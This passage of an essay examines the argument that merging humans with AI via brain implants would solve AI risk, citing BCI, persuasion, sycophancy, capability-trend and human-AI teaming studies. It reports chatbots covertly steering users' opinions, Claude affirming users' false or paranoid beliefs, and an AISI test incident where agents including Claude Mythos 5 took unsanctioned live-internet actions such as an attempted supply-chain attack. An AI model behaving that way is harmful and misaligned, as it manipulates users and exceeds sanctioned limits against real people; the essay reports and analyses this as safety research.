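The clearest example is physical rehabilitation, where a patient recovering the use of an arm practises with a robot that helps to complete each movement. If the robot adapts to maximise completed movements, it will help more and more, and the exercises will go well. But people relearn movements partly by making an effort and getting them wrong, so the patient may recover less. In a BCI for speech, a language model might turn a faint signal into a fluent sentence that isn't quite what the user meant, but that they accept because correcting it is tiring.

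In both examples the divergence is in the device's objective, so it can occur even if the AI has no ambitions and reads the patient's brain correctly. The robot could detect every attempted movement perfectly and still give too much help.

Nagarajan presents no new data, so her article does not show that current devices do this. She proposes testing it by keeping the decoded brain signals the same and varying only the assistance. For instance, researchers could compare no sentence completion, ordinary completion, and completion that asks for confirmation when the signal is weak. They would then ask users whether the result was what they meant, and check how well users do once the assistance is reduced. This would help separate the person's contribution from the machine's, which few studies of brain interfaces have tried to do.

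As a remedy, she proposes that the machine act quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives when it is less sure, and wait for confirmation when a mistake could do harm. This is sensible for a wheelchair, but if a merged AI thinks much faster than its user, frequent confirmation would remove much of the speed that was the reason for merging.

Nobody can yet test a powerful AI that both reads from and writes to a human brain, and it would be unethical to try. In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers at the MIT Media Lab used a language model in place of the brain. A second program, which they call an AI-Symbiont, read the model's internal activity and pushed it in chosen directions. Pushes that suited the task improved the model's performance, but pushes that didn't suit it reduced performance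 by a larger amount.

The researchers suggest that the risks of badly aimed stimulation may therefore be much greater than the benefits of well-aimed stimulation. They may be right, but the simulation is weak evidence for this, because a language model is a poor substitute for a brain and almost any working system is easier to break than to improve. "Misaligned" in this experiment also meant unsuited to the task. The program had no goals of its own, so the simulation is more relevant to clumsy integration than to goal divergence.

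### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A machine can change what people think without a brain implant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, an early language model, with hidden instructions to argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

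People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for social media as people writing alone, and an assistant that opposed it had about the same effect in the other direction. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, because participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only about 11 percent whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who rushed, but it also appeared among those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences.

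Participants' opinions seem to have shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but not trivial for a few minutes with an autocomplete tool. The survey came soon after the writing, so it can't show whether the shifts lasted.

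Most participants did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with it noticed, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

Later experiments on other issues had similar results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two, with 2,582 participants in total, in which attitudes again moved towards the AI's position and most people again failed to notice. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as plain text, so part of the effect comes from people working the AI's points into their own writing. Warning people before or after the task made no difference.

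In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them, keystroke by keystroke, and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers normally begin by searching their memories for something to say. With an AI assistant, they often judged a suggestion that had appeared before they finished thinking instead, and then developed it. Topics that the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writers had accepted directly.

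The assistant influenced which ideas the writers considered. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but editing could not supply ideas that had never occurred to them.

This complicates what advocates of merging say about harmony. Here the person and the machine agreed more at the end of the session than at the start, and the person felt no conflict or loss of control. Someone who saw only the end might conclude that the two had agreed all along. A merged system could come to have a single set of goals in the same way, and neither the person's contentment nor a lack of inner conflict would show whose goals they had originally been.

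This finding is easy to overstate, however. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the model a strong opinion and chose a topic on which few people have firm views. The participants were also writing about that topic, so they could hardly avoid the model's suggestions. In ordinary life, people mostly use AI for other things.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether they supported or opposed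 the policy. It was meant to do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation.

Eight weeks of this quiet campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Some participants who had used an ordinary version of the chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, and it moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the policy, the quiet campaign would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21, though the 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

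One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, the subject hadn't come up for two-thirds of the people the chatbot was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, it never came up for 40 percent of them.

The rarity of the chatbot's arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Even among people who did hear the chatbot's side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it few, but were no more persuaded. The arguments may have been too slight. In a typical conversation where the subject came up, the chatbot gave it 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

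The same chatbot could be persuasive when people paid attention to the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with it and, for some of them, instructed it to be positive about social media. Those participants' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and much of the change remained three weeks later. The shift is close to the one Jakesch and colleagues found with their writing assistant, though the two studies used different measures. Attention to the subject seems to matter a great deal, and rather more than weeks of familiarity with the machine.

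The experiment also tested whether a company could get away with steering its users. A real attempt came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues' chatbot steered people far more subtly, but they still found it slightly more biased than the ordinary version. They used it just as much during the study but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company would have annoyed its customers and gained very little.

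That is reassuring, within limits. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they note that training a model to persuade can make it more effective. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. And companies' commercial self-interest protects people only from influence they dislike. Users may resent an AI that argues with their politics, but they might well remain customers of one that flatters them.

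### Advice that people like and later regret

Conversations with an existing chatbot show some signs of this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which gave them unusual access to the data but also meant the company was examining its own product.

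Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

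In one common pattern, the chatbot wrote messages to a partner or relative and the user sent them word for word. Some users came back regretting it, writing "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Having a chatbot speak for them in their own name is about as close as chatbots get to Urban's "I got it", but these users didn't recognise themselves in what it had written.

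The chatbot seldom imposed anything on users. They asked it what to say or whether they were in the right, and it answered. When it distorted people's beliefs, it did so mostly by agreeing with them, sometimes even when they believed that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to argue against its users' views and hardly changed them, whereas a chatbot that agrees with its users doesn't meet that resistance.

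Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Conversations in which people had actually adopted false beliefs also got a higher share, perhaps because those people didn't know the beliefs were false. The share was lower than average only when people had acted against their own values, and often said so.

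AI companies train their models on people's preferences between answers, and a company that trained on approval alone might end up encouraging these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind used in training, which Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it 360 invented conversations designed to bring out bad advice and had it pick the best of up to 32 possible answers. Harmful answers became neither much more nor much less common. So the scoring was better than raw approval would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

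The approval ratings also show how hard it is to define "the user's goals". A user may want help writing a message to an ex-partner at midnight, then wish a week later that the chatbot had talked them out of it. A chatbot that perfectly served the first wish would go against the second, much like the addict's helper in the previous section. The maker's interests are involved because the company sees the approval immediately and may never hear about the regret.

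The figures should be treated with caution. The researchers saw single conversations, so they mostly couldn't tell what people did afterwards. They found confirmed cases of actions that people regretted in only 0.018 percent of conversations, but someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has no particular reason to go back and tell it. Another version of Claude rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Among conversations that users rated, troubling ones became more common over the previous year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed or whether different people had started giving ratings.

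### Would a closer connection make things worse?

The simplest way to apply these studies to merging is to assume that an implant would have the same effects as a chatbot, but stronger. There are some grounds for this. Velez and colleagues' chatbot failed partly because it needed an opening, and an AI that took part in all of someone's thinking would always have one. Its influence would also be harder to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's covert persuasion has to appear in what it writes, so outsiders can send it questions and compare the answers. An implant that altered feelings directly would leave no text for them to check.

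In the same experiment, however, more exposure didn't produce more persuasion, and four weeks of getting to know the chatbot didn't make its hints effective. An implant might run into similar limits, or the brain might adapt to it, as people learn to ignore a ticking clock. The DBS cases suggest that direct stimulation can change preferences without any argument, but they don't show that a device could steer someone towards a chosen opinion. Stimulation made one man fond of Johnny Cash unintentionally, and producing a chosen opinion would require far more precise control.

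None of the experiments tested whether an AI would develop goals that conflict with its user's. The Jakesch and Velez teams told their models what to argue, so their results show only how a model's slant can reach a person. Whether a capable AI would develop a slant that nobody intended is a question about training, and the evidence on it comes from experiments like those with the misplaced coin, not from studies of implants.

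Every machine in this section was a separate product, attached to a person after it was finished, so the failures of an autocomplete tool can't refute a claim about a much tighter union. But even the most successful cases don't support the merger argument. Patient 6 felt at one with a device that only gave warnings, and the UCLA copilot worked well because its designers had built it to help with whichever block the user chose.

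The studies are more useful against a smaller claim that advocates often rely on, that people would notice if the machine's goals began to replace their own. Participants often didn't notice, even in tasks lasting a few minutes and after a warning. A merged person would need some check that doesn't depend on how the merger feels to them.

Nagarajan suggests reducing the assistance and seeing what remains, which is probably the best approach available. After some time without the AI, a person could look back at what they had done with it and decide whether they still agreed. This should work well for someone who has used a writing assistant for a month, but it is less clear that someone who has thought with an AI for twenty years would be the right judge without it.

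## Whether the human part could keep up

A person could be in charge when a merger begins but lose control later, because AI systems improve every few months and the brain doesn't. The merger argument's third premise requires the human part to keep up and merging to arrive before dangerous AI. Kurzweil admitted in 2001, four years before he wrote that AI "will be us", that the human part would keep up only for a while.

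### A trillion-trillionth of the whole

The case against keeping up is mostly arithmetic. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, estimates that the brain has a hundred billion neurons, each with about ten thousand connections that carry at most ten bits a second. That makes 10¹⁶ bits per second. He then imagines a hand-held computer that stores one bit on every atom and processes about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. If someone joined this computer to their brain, the brain would do

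10¹⁶ / 10⁴⁰ = 10⁻²⁴

of the processing, or one part in a trillion trillion.

De Garis expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, and nobody has built it. But his argument can hold even if he greatly overestimated the computer's power. If the computer were only a thousand times as powerful as the brain, the brain would still do 0.1 percent of the work.

Some of the people de Garis calls Cyborgs hope that if everybody merges, there will be no war between those who want godlike machines and those who want to stop them. He expects merging to bring that war closer, because the opponents would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and a machine. His prediction of a war that kills billions is speculation, but people who fear such a machine would have little reason to fear it less because a trillion-trillionth of it is a brain.

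Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Kurzweil made the same argument, and cite his reply to the Hawking interview, *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). In it, Kurzweil rejected Hawking's other proposal, genetic engineering, because machines would already be ahead of the first engineered children by the time they grew up. He welcomed direct links between brains and computers, and expected microscopic robots to enter the brain without surgery, communicate wirelessly with its neurons and add trillions of new connections. But even this, he wrote, would "only keep pace with the ongoing exponential growth of AI" for a couple more decades, until around the middle of the century. He credited Moravec with pointing out that a hybrid brain would end up almost entirely non-biological, which would make the biological portion "pretty trivial".

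Kurzweil conceded this about a technology far beyond any existing implant, so better electrodes wouldn't remove the problem. He took comfort in the idea that machine intelligence would still derive from human intelligence, and that people could shape it to reflect their values "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". That may be true, but it would apply equally to an AI that had never been connected to a brain.

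Musk's and Kurzweil's figures concern computing power, so they don't settle whether the human part's goals would still guide the merged system. On Musk's account, the monkey brain does little of the thinking but still sets the goals. Someone who inherits a shipping company can likewise decide where the ships go without knowing how to sail, but only because the captains take orders and the law will help if they don't. A biological part that added nothing to the system's performance would depend on the AI part continuing to defer to it. An aligned AI part might defer indefinitely, but if it were unaligned, the person's main protection would be keeping up with it, which Kurzweil expected to be possible only until around 2050.

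### Ten bits a second

Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much cleverer. In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), he listed medical risks such as infection, bleeding and electrodes that shift, and argued that people could get most of the benefits more safely by looking at a screen. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large area of cortex interprets them. People are limited by how fast they can make sense of information, so sending the brain more of it would do little good without also upgrading the parts that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. Anyone who could build a replacement for those parts would have built a human-level AI, which would not need to be implanted.

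niplav notes that the chapter is about whether brain interfaces could produce superintelligence, not about whether the result would be aligned. That makes it a poor reply to Musk's claim about the control problem, but a good one to the claim that people could keep up.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate that people doing skilled tasks produce about ten bits of information a second. A very fast typist, for example, enters about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for other skilled activities, including solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, even though the senses take in about a billion bits a second. They suggested that Musk use a telephone instead of a brain implant, because they predicted that his brain would communicate with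 a computer at only about ten bits a second through the implant.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that this figure covers only deliberate choices. It leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control that keeps a person upright or adjusts their grip on a slipping cup. They are surely right that the brain as a whole processes more than ten bits per second. But a merged system would need the person's decisions more than their sense of balance, and the decisions are the slow part. An implant might also pick up reactions that people never put into words, but that wouldn't make them think faster.

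The best implants are now close to Zheng and Meister's figure. Neuralink says that a trial participant has controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, a Russian news report). That is like picking the right square from a grid of 1,024 slightly more than once a second. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reports that this is faster than able-bodied people manage. This is remarkable for someone who can't move their hands. It also suggests that Neuralink has enabled paralysed people to operate a computer as well as everyone else, or slightly better, but everyone else is already falling behind AI.

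### What implants do now

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. The implant reads signals from the part of his brain that controls movement, and software outside his head turns them into cursor movements. He can play chess and browse the web with it, which has changed his life. It puts no AI into his thinking, although Ashlee Vance writes in LIFE magazine's *The Merge* that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" while other people talk to it through chat windows.

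Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active trials. One tests whether people with quadriplegia can control computers and robotic arms, and the other tests decoding words from the brain activity of people with severe speech impairments. A planned trial for people with severe vision impairment is the most relevant to merging because the device would have to send signals into the brain, but restoring sight falls far short of supplying thoughts.

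Speech implants have made impressive progress. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who has used his implant independently every day for two years and works full time. When researchers first reported on him in 2024, he spoke at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation.

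All these devices have far fewer connections than a close union would seem to need.

| System | Approximate number of channels or fibres | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron's implant | 16 | Detecting intended movements from inside a blood vessel |
| Neuralink's implant | 1,000 | Controlling a cursor, and speech in trials |
| Paradromics' implant | 1,600 | Speech |
| Precision Neuroscience's surface array | 4,000 | Controlling prosthetic devices |
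| Corpus callosum | 200 million | Connecting the two halves of the brain |

The natural comparison is the corpus callosum, whose few hundred million connections let the two halves of the brain act as one person. An AI might need as many to exchange signals with the brain the way the brain's own regions do. Neuralink's implant sends its data by Bluetooth. A link with several hundred thousand times the capacity would probably need optical cables through the skull, an outside power supply and a way to remove heat, and it is hard to imagine a regulator approving that for a healthy customer.

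Progress on this has been slow. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from a thousand connections to three hundred million would require about 18 doublings, or more than 120 years at that rate.

The number of channels can be a poor guide to performance, though. Most of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out within weeks of his operation, but Neuralink more than restored his speed with the cursor by improving the software. Perhaps a merger could also work with fewer connections than the corpus callosum has. But controlling a cursor requires only a direction and a click, and nobody knows how many connections a person and an AI would need to share a train of thought.

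### How long a head start lasts

niplav's objection to faster interfaces is that they help people by a constant factor while AI keeps improving. A rough calculation shows how quickly the advantage might disappear.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of mostly software tasks. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

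Suppose an implant multiplies a person's reach by *k*, and the reach of AI doubles every *d* months. AI then cancels the gain after

*d* × log₂ *k* months.

A tenfold gain would last about 12 months, because it equals about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) at 3.6 months each. A hundredfold gain would last two years, and a thousandfold gain three. Each further tenfold increase would add one more year, though it might require an entirely new kind of implant.

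This is an illustration, not a forecast. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as fast or clever. No one has shown that an implant multiplies what a healthy person can do by two, let alone ten.

AI may also do less well at real work than METR's results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of those results with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. This is a serious objection to using METR's chart to measure what AI can do in an office, but it matters less here because the calculation depends on how fast AI improves, not its current ability. If AI in real offices were 33 times worse than the chart implies but improved at the same rate, a tenfold gain would still last a year.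 But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If the true doubling time were a year, the tenfold gain would last a little over three years.

The pace could also increase, since AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (the uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

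Implants can't improve nearly this fast. Nearly three years after Arbaugh's operation, Neuralink is still running trials. If a company invented an implant ten times better than today's and spent three years testing it, AI improving at METR's rate would have gained a thousandfold by the time the implant reached its first customer.

### When the person slows the system down

A person might not need to match an AI if the two together could do better than either alone. niplav grants that this can happen while the AI is weaker than the person. Once the AI passes human level at most of what a task requires, the person becomes the bottleneck, because the rest of the system has to wait for them and translate its ideas into terms they can follow. A rival that left the person out would then have the advantage.

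Suppose a job needs a hundred hours of human work, and a person insists on doing ten of them. An AI that works a thousand times as fast as a person would finish the other ninety in about five minutes, but the job would still take ten hours. An implant that doubled the person's speed would cut this to five hours, while the AI alone would finish the whole job in six minutes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole.

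The person's ten hours might still make the result much better, but the experimental evidence is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Behind the average, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was the better partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. This is presumably because people who are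 better at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. Later AI systems are far more capable than the ones tested. If the pattern holds, more capable AI means more tasks on which including a person makes the result worse, which is a problem for the merger argument. Teams did gain more often on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, than on tasks that involved making decisions.

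A more recent experiment had a similar result with chatbots. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When the chatbots were given the same descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using those chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, which was no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. Some left out important symptoms, and others missed the right answer when the chatbot gave it.

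Advocates of brain interfaces could fairly call this a communication failure that a wider channel might fix. But in that experiment, a wider channel could at best have brought the pair up to the 95 percent that the chatbot achieved alone.

Chess has the longest record of such teams. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers had removed most of his advantage. Human players could still add a good deal to a machine, though. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good way of using a machine could beat a strong machine alone.

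For perhaps fifteen years, teams of humans and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. The humans got no worse at chess, but the programs improved. In top correspondence chess, where players may use any program they like, almost every game now ends in a draw, and someone who overrules a leading program is usually making a mistake. Advocates who cite these teams as a model for merging are relying on results from that earlier period.

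Many decisions in life lack the clear definition of winning that chess has, and people seem to have an advantage for now on questions of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a person could still contribute something valuable to a merged system, especially in deciding what is worth doing. But this advantage depends on a gap in AI's abilities that companies are working hard to close.

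### Could people catch up?

Defenders of merging have several replies, most of which accept that present implants are inadequate. One is that wires are the wrong technology. Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons using molecules and carry signals in and out using ultrasound. This could in principle reach far more of the brain without cutting into it, but molecules spread slowly and in all directions, and the skull distorts sound waves.

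Neuralink has considered growing the connections instead. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a layer of neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the brain. The new neurons would grow into the tissue, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and send signals back with light. This avoids pushing brain tissue aside, as every wire thread does. It might also come closer to the brain-like extension that Sotala and Yampolskiy thought could preserve a person's values. But two of the inventors left to found another company in 2021, so the idea is at least five years old, and a patent doesn't require a working product.

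Some defenders expect the gains to compound. *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a loop in which better implants produce smarter engineers, who produce still better implants. If that happened, the advantage niplav describes wouldn't stay constant. But the essay adds that each upgrade would have to be gradual, so that the person could adjust and still feel like themselves. An AI improving its successor wouldn't need that adjustment period. The essay's loop ends when most of the person's consciousness comes from the implant and it is safe to "kill" the biological brain. The human part would then cease to exist, which is close to what de Garis predicted.

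A more practical hope is that AI will speed up neuroscience, and it is already helping. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Neuralink collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trial participants, most of which lay unused because nobody had labelled them. The company has now trained a model on them, and Jin reports that this has made setting up the implant for a user several times faster. AI might also design better materials and find new ways through the skull.

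AI can't speed up everything. In October 2026, Paradromics announced more than four years of stable recordings from its electrodes in two sheep. That is good evidence that the electrodes last, but the company could only get it by waiting that long. If AI made the growth in recorded neurons ten times as fast, the 120 years would shrink to about 12, and companies would still have to show that the resulting implants were safe in people. An AI capable enough to speed up neuroscience that much would also be working on AI research, where an experiment may take a week and doesn't require surgery. So the help would arrive late, and it would come from a very capable AI that hadn't merged with people and that somebody would already have had to make safe.

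The remaining reply is to slow AI down until people can catch up. This would work if governments could do it. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to three years, a tenfold gain would take ten years instead of one, long enough to develop the next implant. niplav adds that AI researchers would want the implants too, so a general increase in intelligence might speed up both sides equally. Slowing AI is still the only one of these replies that deals directly with the timing problem, but it requires governments and companies to agree to limits and check that everyone keeps to them. That is AI safety work, and on this plan it would have to succeed before merging could begin to help.

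## What AI safety work would remain if merging succeeded

Suppose the first three premises of the merger argument are true: people can actually merge with AI, a merged person keeps their own goals, and merging arrives early enough for people to keep up with AI. The argument still depends on the fourth premise, that little danger remains from unmerged AI or from conflict among merged people, and the fifth, that safety work is therefore worth less than it seems.

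### AI that nobody has merged with

Merging would not change AI systems that run on their own in data centres, and companies would still have reasons to build them. A firm that needs ten thousand bookkeepers could run ten thousand copies of a program instead of hiring merged people, who would each need an operation, a salary and sleep. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that autonomous systems tend to take over wherever the stakes are high, opponents are hostile and speed matters, as in share trading and missile defence. Merged people who kept up with AI might be fast enough for those jobs, but copies of a program would still be cheaper.

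In July 2026, unmerged AI agents surprised their testers during a routine test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off so that the institute could see what they were capable of. The technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, reports 19 cases in 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations.

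In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack to solve its challenge, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 did this and draws wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight. According to the technical paper, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Models from other companies do similar things. In September, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic investigated separate incidents and could not find a single root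 cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it found that such reasoning had become less common across its models over time.

The test was deliberately permissive, so its result is weak evidence of how often an agent sold to the public would behave like this. But merging would not have helped, because nobody was joined to Mythos 5, and the agent could have done the same thing even if half of London had merged with AI that summer.

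The agents' activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff who had merged with AI, being faster and cleverer, might have needed only an hour. But catching agents that misbehave and finding out why they did it is AI safety work, and it shouldn't be reduced just because merged people would be better at it.

Hibbard recommended something similar in 2005. He expected some people to design machines that broke the rules, and thought the best defence was to develop law-abiding AIs that could help find and eliminate the rule-breaking ones. Kurzweil had written that no purely technical strategy could work against dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence will always get round measures devised by a lesser one. If Kurzweil is right, merged people would have to keep up with the most capable unmerged AI anywhere, which is much harder than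 keeping up with the average one. Hibbard replied that the greater intelligence could be designed not to want to get round the measures. Designing it that way is alignment work, which would be as necessary after merging as before.

### Which of us?

Even if merging prevented a struggle between two species, as Altman hoped, people could still fight each other. When Kurzweil wrote that AI "will be us", Hibbard asked which of us he meant. Hibbard argued that without regulation, AI would extend existing military and economic competition, whether it improved people's brains or merely served its owners. He thought the gaps in intelligence between people would grow wider than the gap between people and their pets. He expected those at the top to keep all their competitive instincts and to show everyone else about as much respect as people now show animals.

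This objection accepts the second premise entirely. The winners in Hibbard's future have human goals, and that is what worries him.

Musk answered part of this in the Wait But Why interview, though he wasn't replying to Hibbard. He said that everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, so that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would make decisions about the future together. He compared AI to Superman's powers, saying it would be great if everyone came from Krypton, but if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality, "then we've got a problem". Urban added that many Supermen would keep one another in check.

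Wide access would be better than a monopoly, but Musk described a world in which everybody already has the technology, and some people would get it first. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a research team that uploaded itself and ran much faster than everyone else might wield tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. The first people to merge would have to be just as trustworthy, and the better merging works, the more power they would have before others caught up.

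Not everybody would want to merge, either. Hibbard noted that Kurzweil's own book quotes a warning from Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, that most Americans would not "simply sit still" while an elite uploaded itself into paradise.

Urban's checks and balances also depend on defence being about as easy as attack. Suppose a billion people merge, and a hundred of them would release a deadly virus if they knew how. The rest can restrain them only if stopping an epidemic is roughly as easy as starting one, and it probably isn't. Kurzweil seems to have seen this problem in biology. Hibbard points out that Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* in October 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, although Kurzweil's book recommended an open free market as the best way for AI to reflect human values.

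### Rule by implant

Jack Rafferty (2021) presents the most extreme version of the worry about power, claiming that brain interfaces could make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictators often fall because they can't tell who is secretly disloyal. A device that read attitudes from the brain would reveal this, and one that also wrote to the brain could let them punish disloyal thoughts as they occurred or make citizens physically unable to feel anger at the state. Nuclear weapons would deter foreign invasion, which could otherwise end the regime.

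Rafferty then considers the long run. At present, democracies sometimes collapse into dictatorships, and dictatorships sometimes give way to democracy. If implants kept dictatorships from becoming democracies but didn't prevent the reverse, free countries would disappear one by one and never come back.

A small model shows how much of this depends on dictatorships lasting forever. Let *f* be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given decade, and *e* the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. The share of free countries, *s*, settles where the two flows balance, so that

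*f*·*s* = *e*·(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *e* / (*e* + *f*).

If *e* and *f* are both 5 percent, half of all countries are free in the long run. If implants cut *e* to 0.5 percent and leave *f* alone, the share falls to one in eleven. Rafferty's argument therefore works even if implants make dictatorships much more durable but not immortal. It also requires *f* to stay the same, though, and free countries might use the technology too. For instance, their generals might agree to implants that would reveal a planned coup. If that cut *f* to 0.5 percent as well, the share would return to half.

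Devices may never read political loyalty reliably. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI in brain implants, points out that the best speech implants read from the regions that control movement, and pick up attempts to speak rather than private thoughts. Rafferty doubts that companies will stop there, since reading from more of the brain would make their products more useful.

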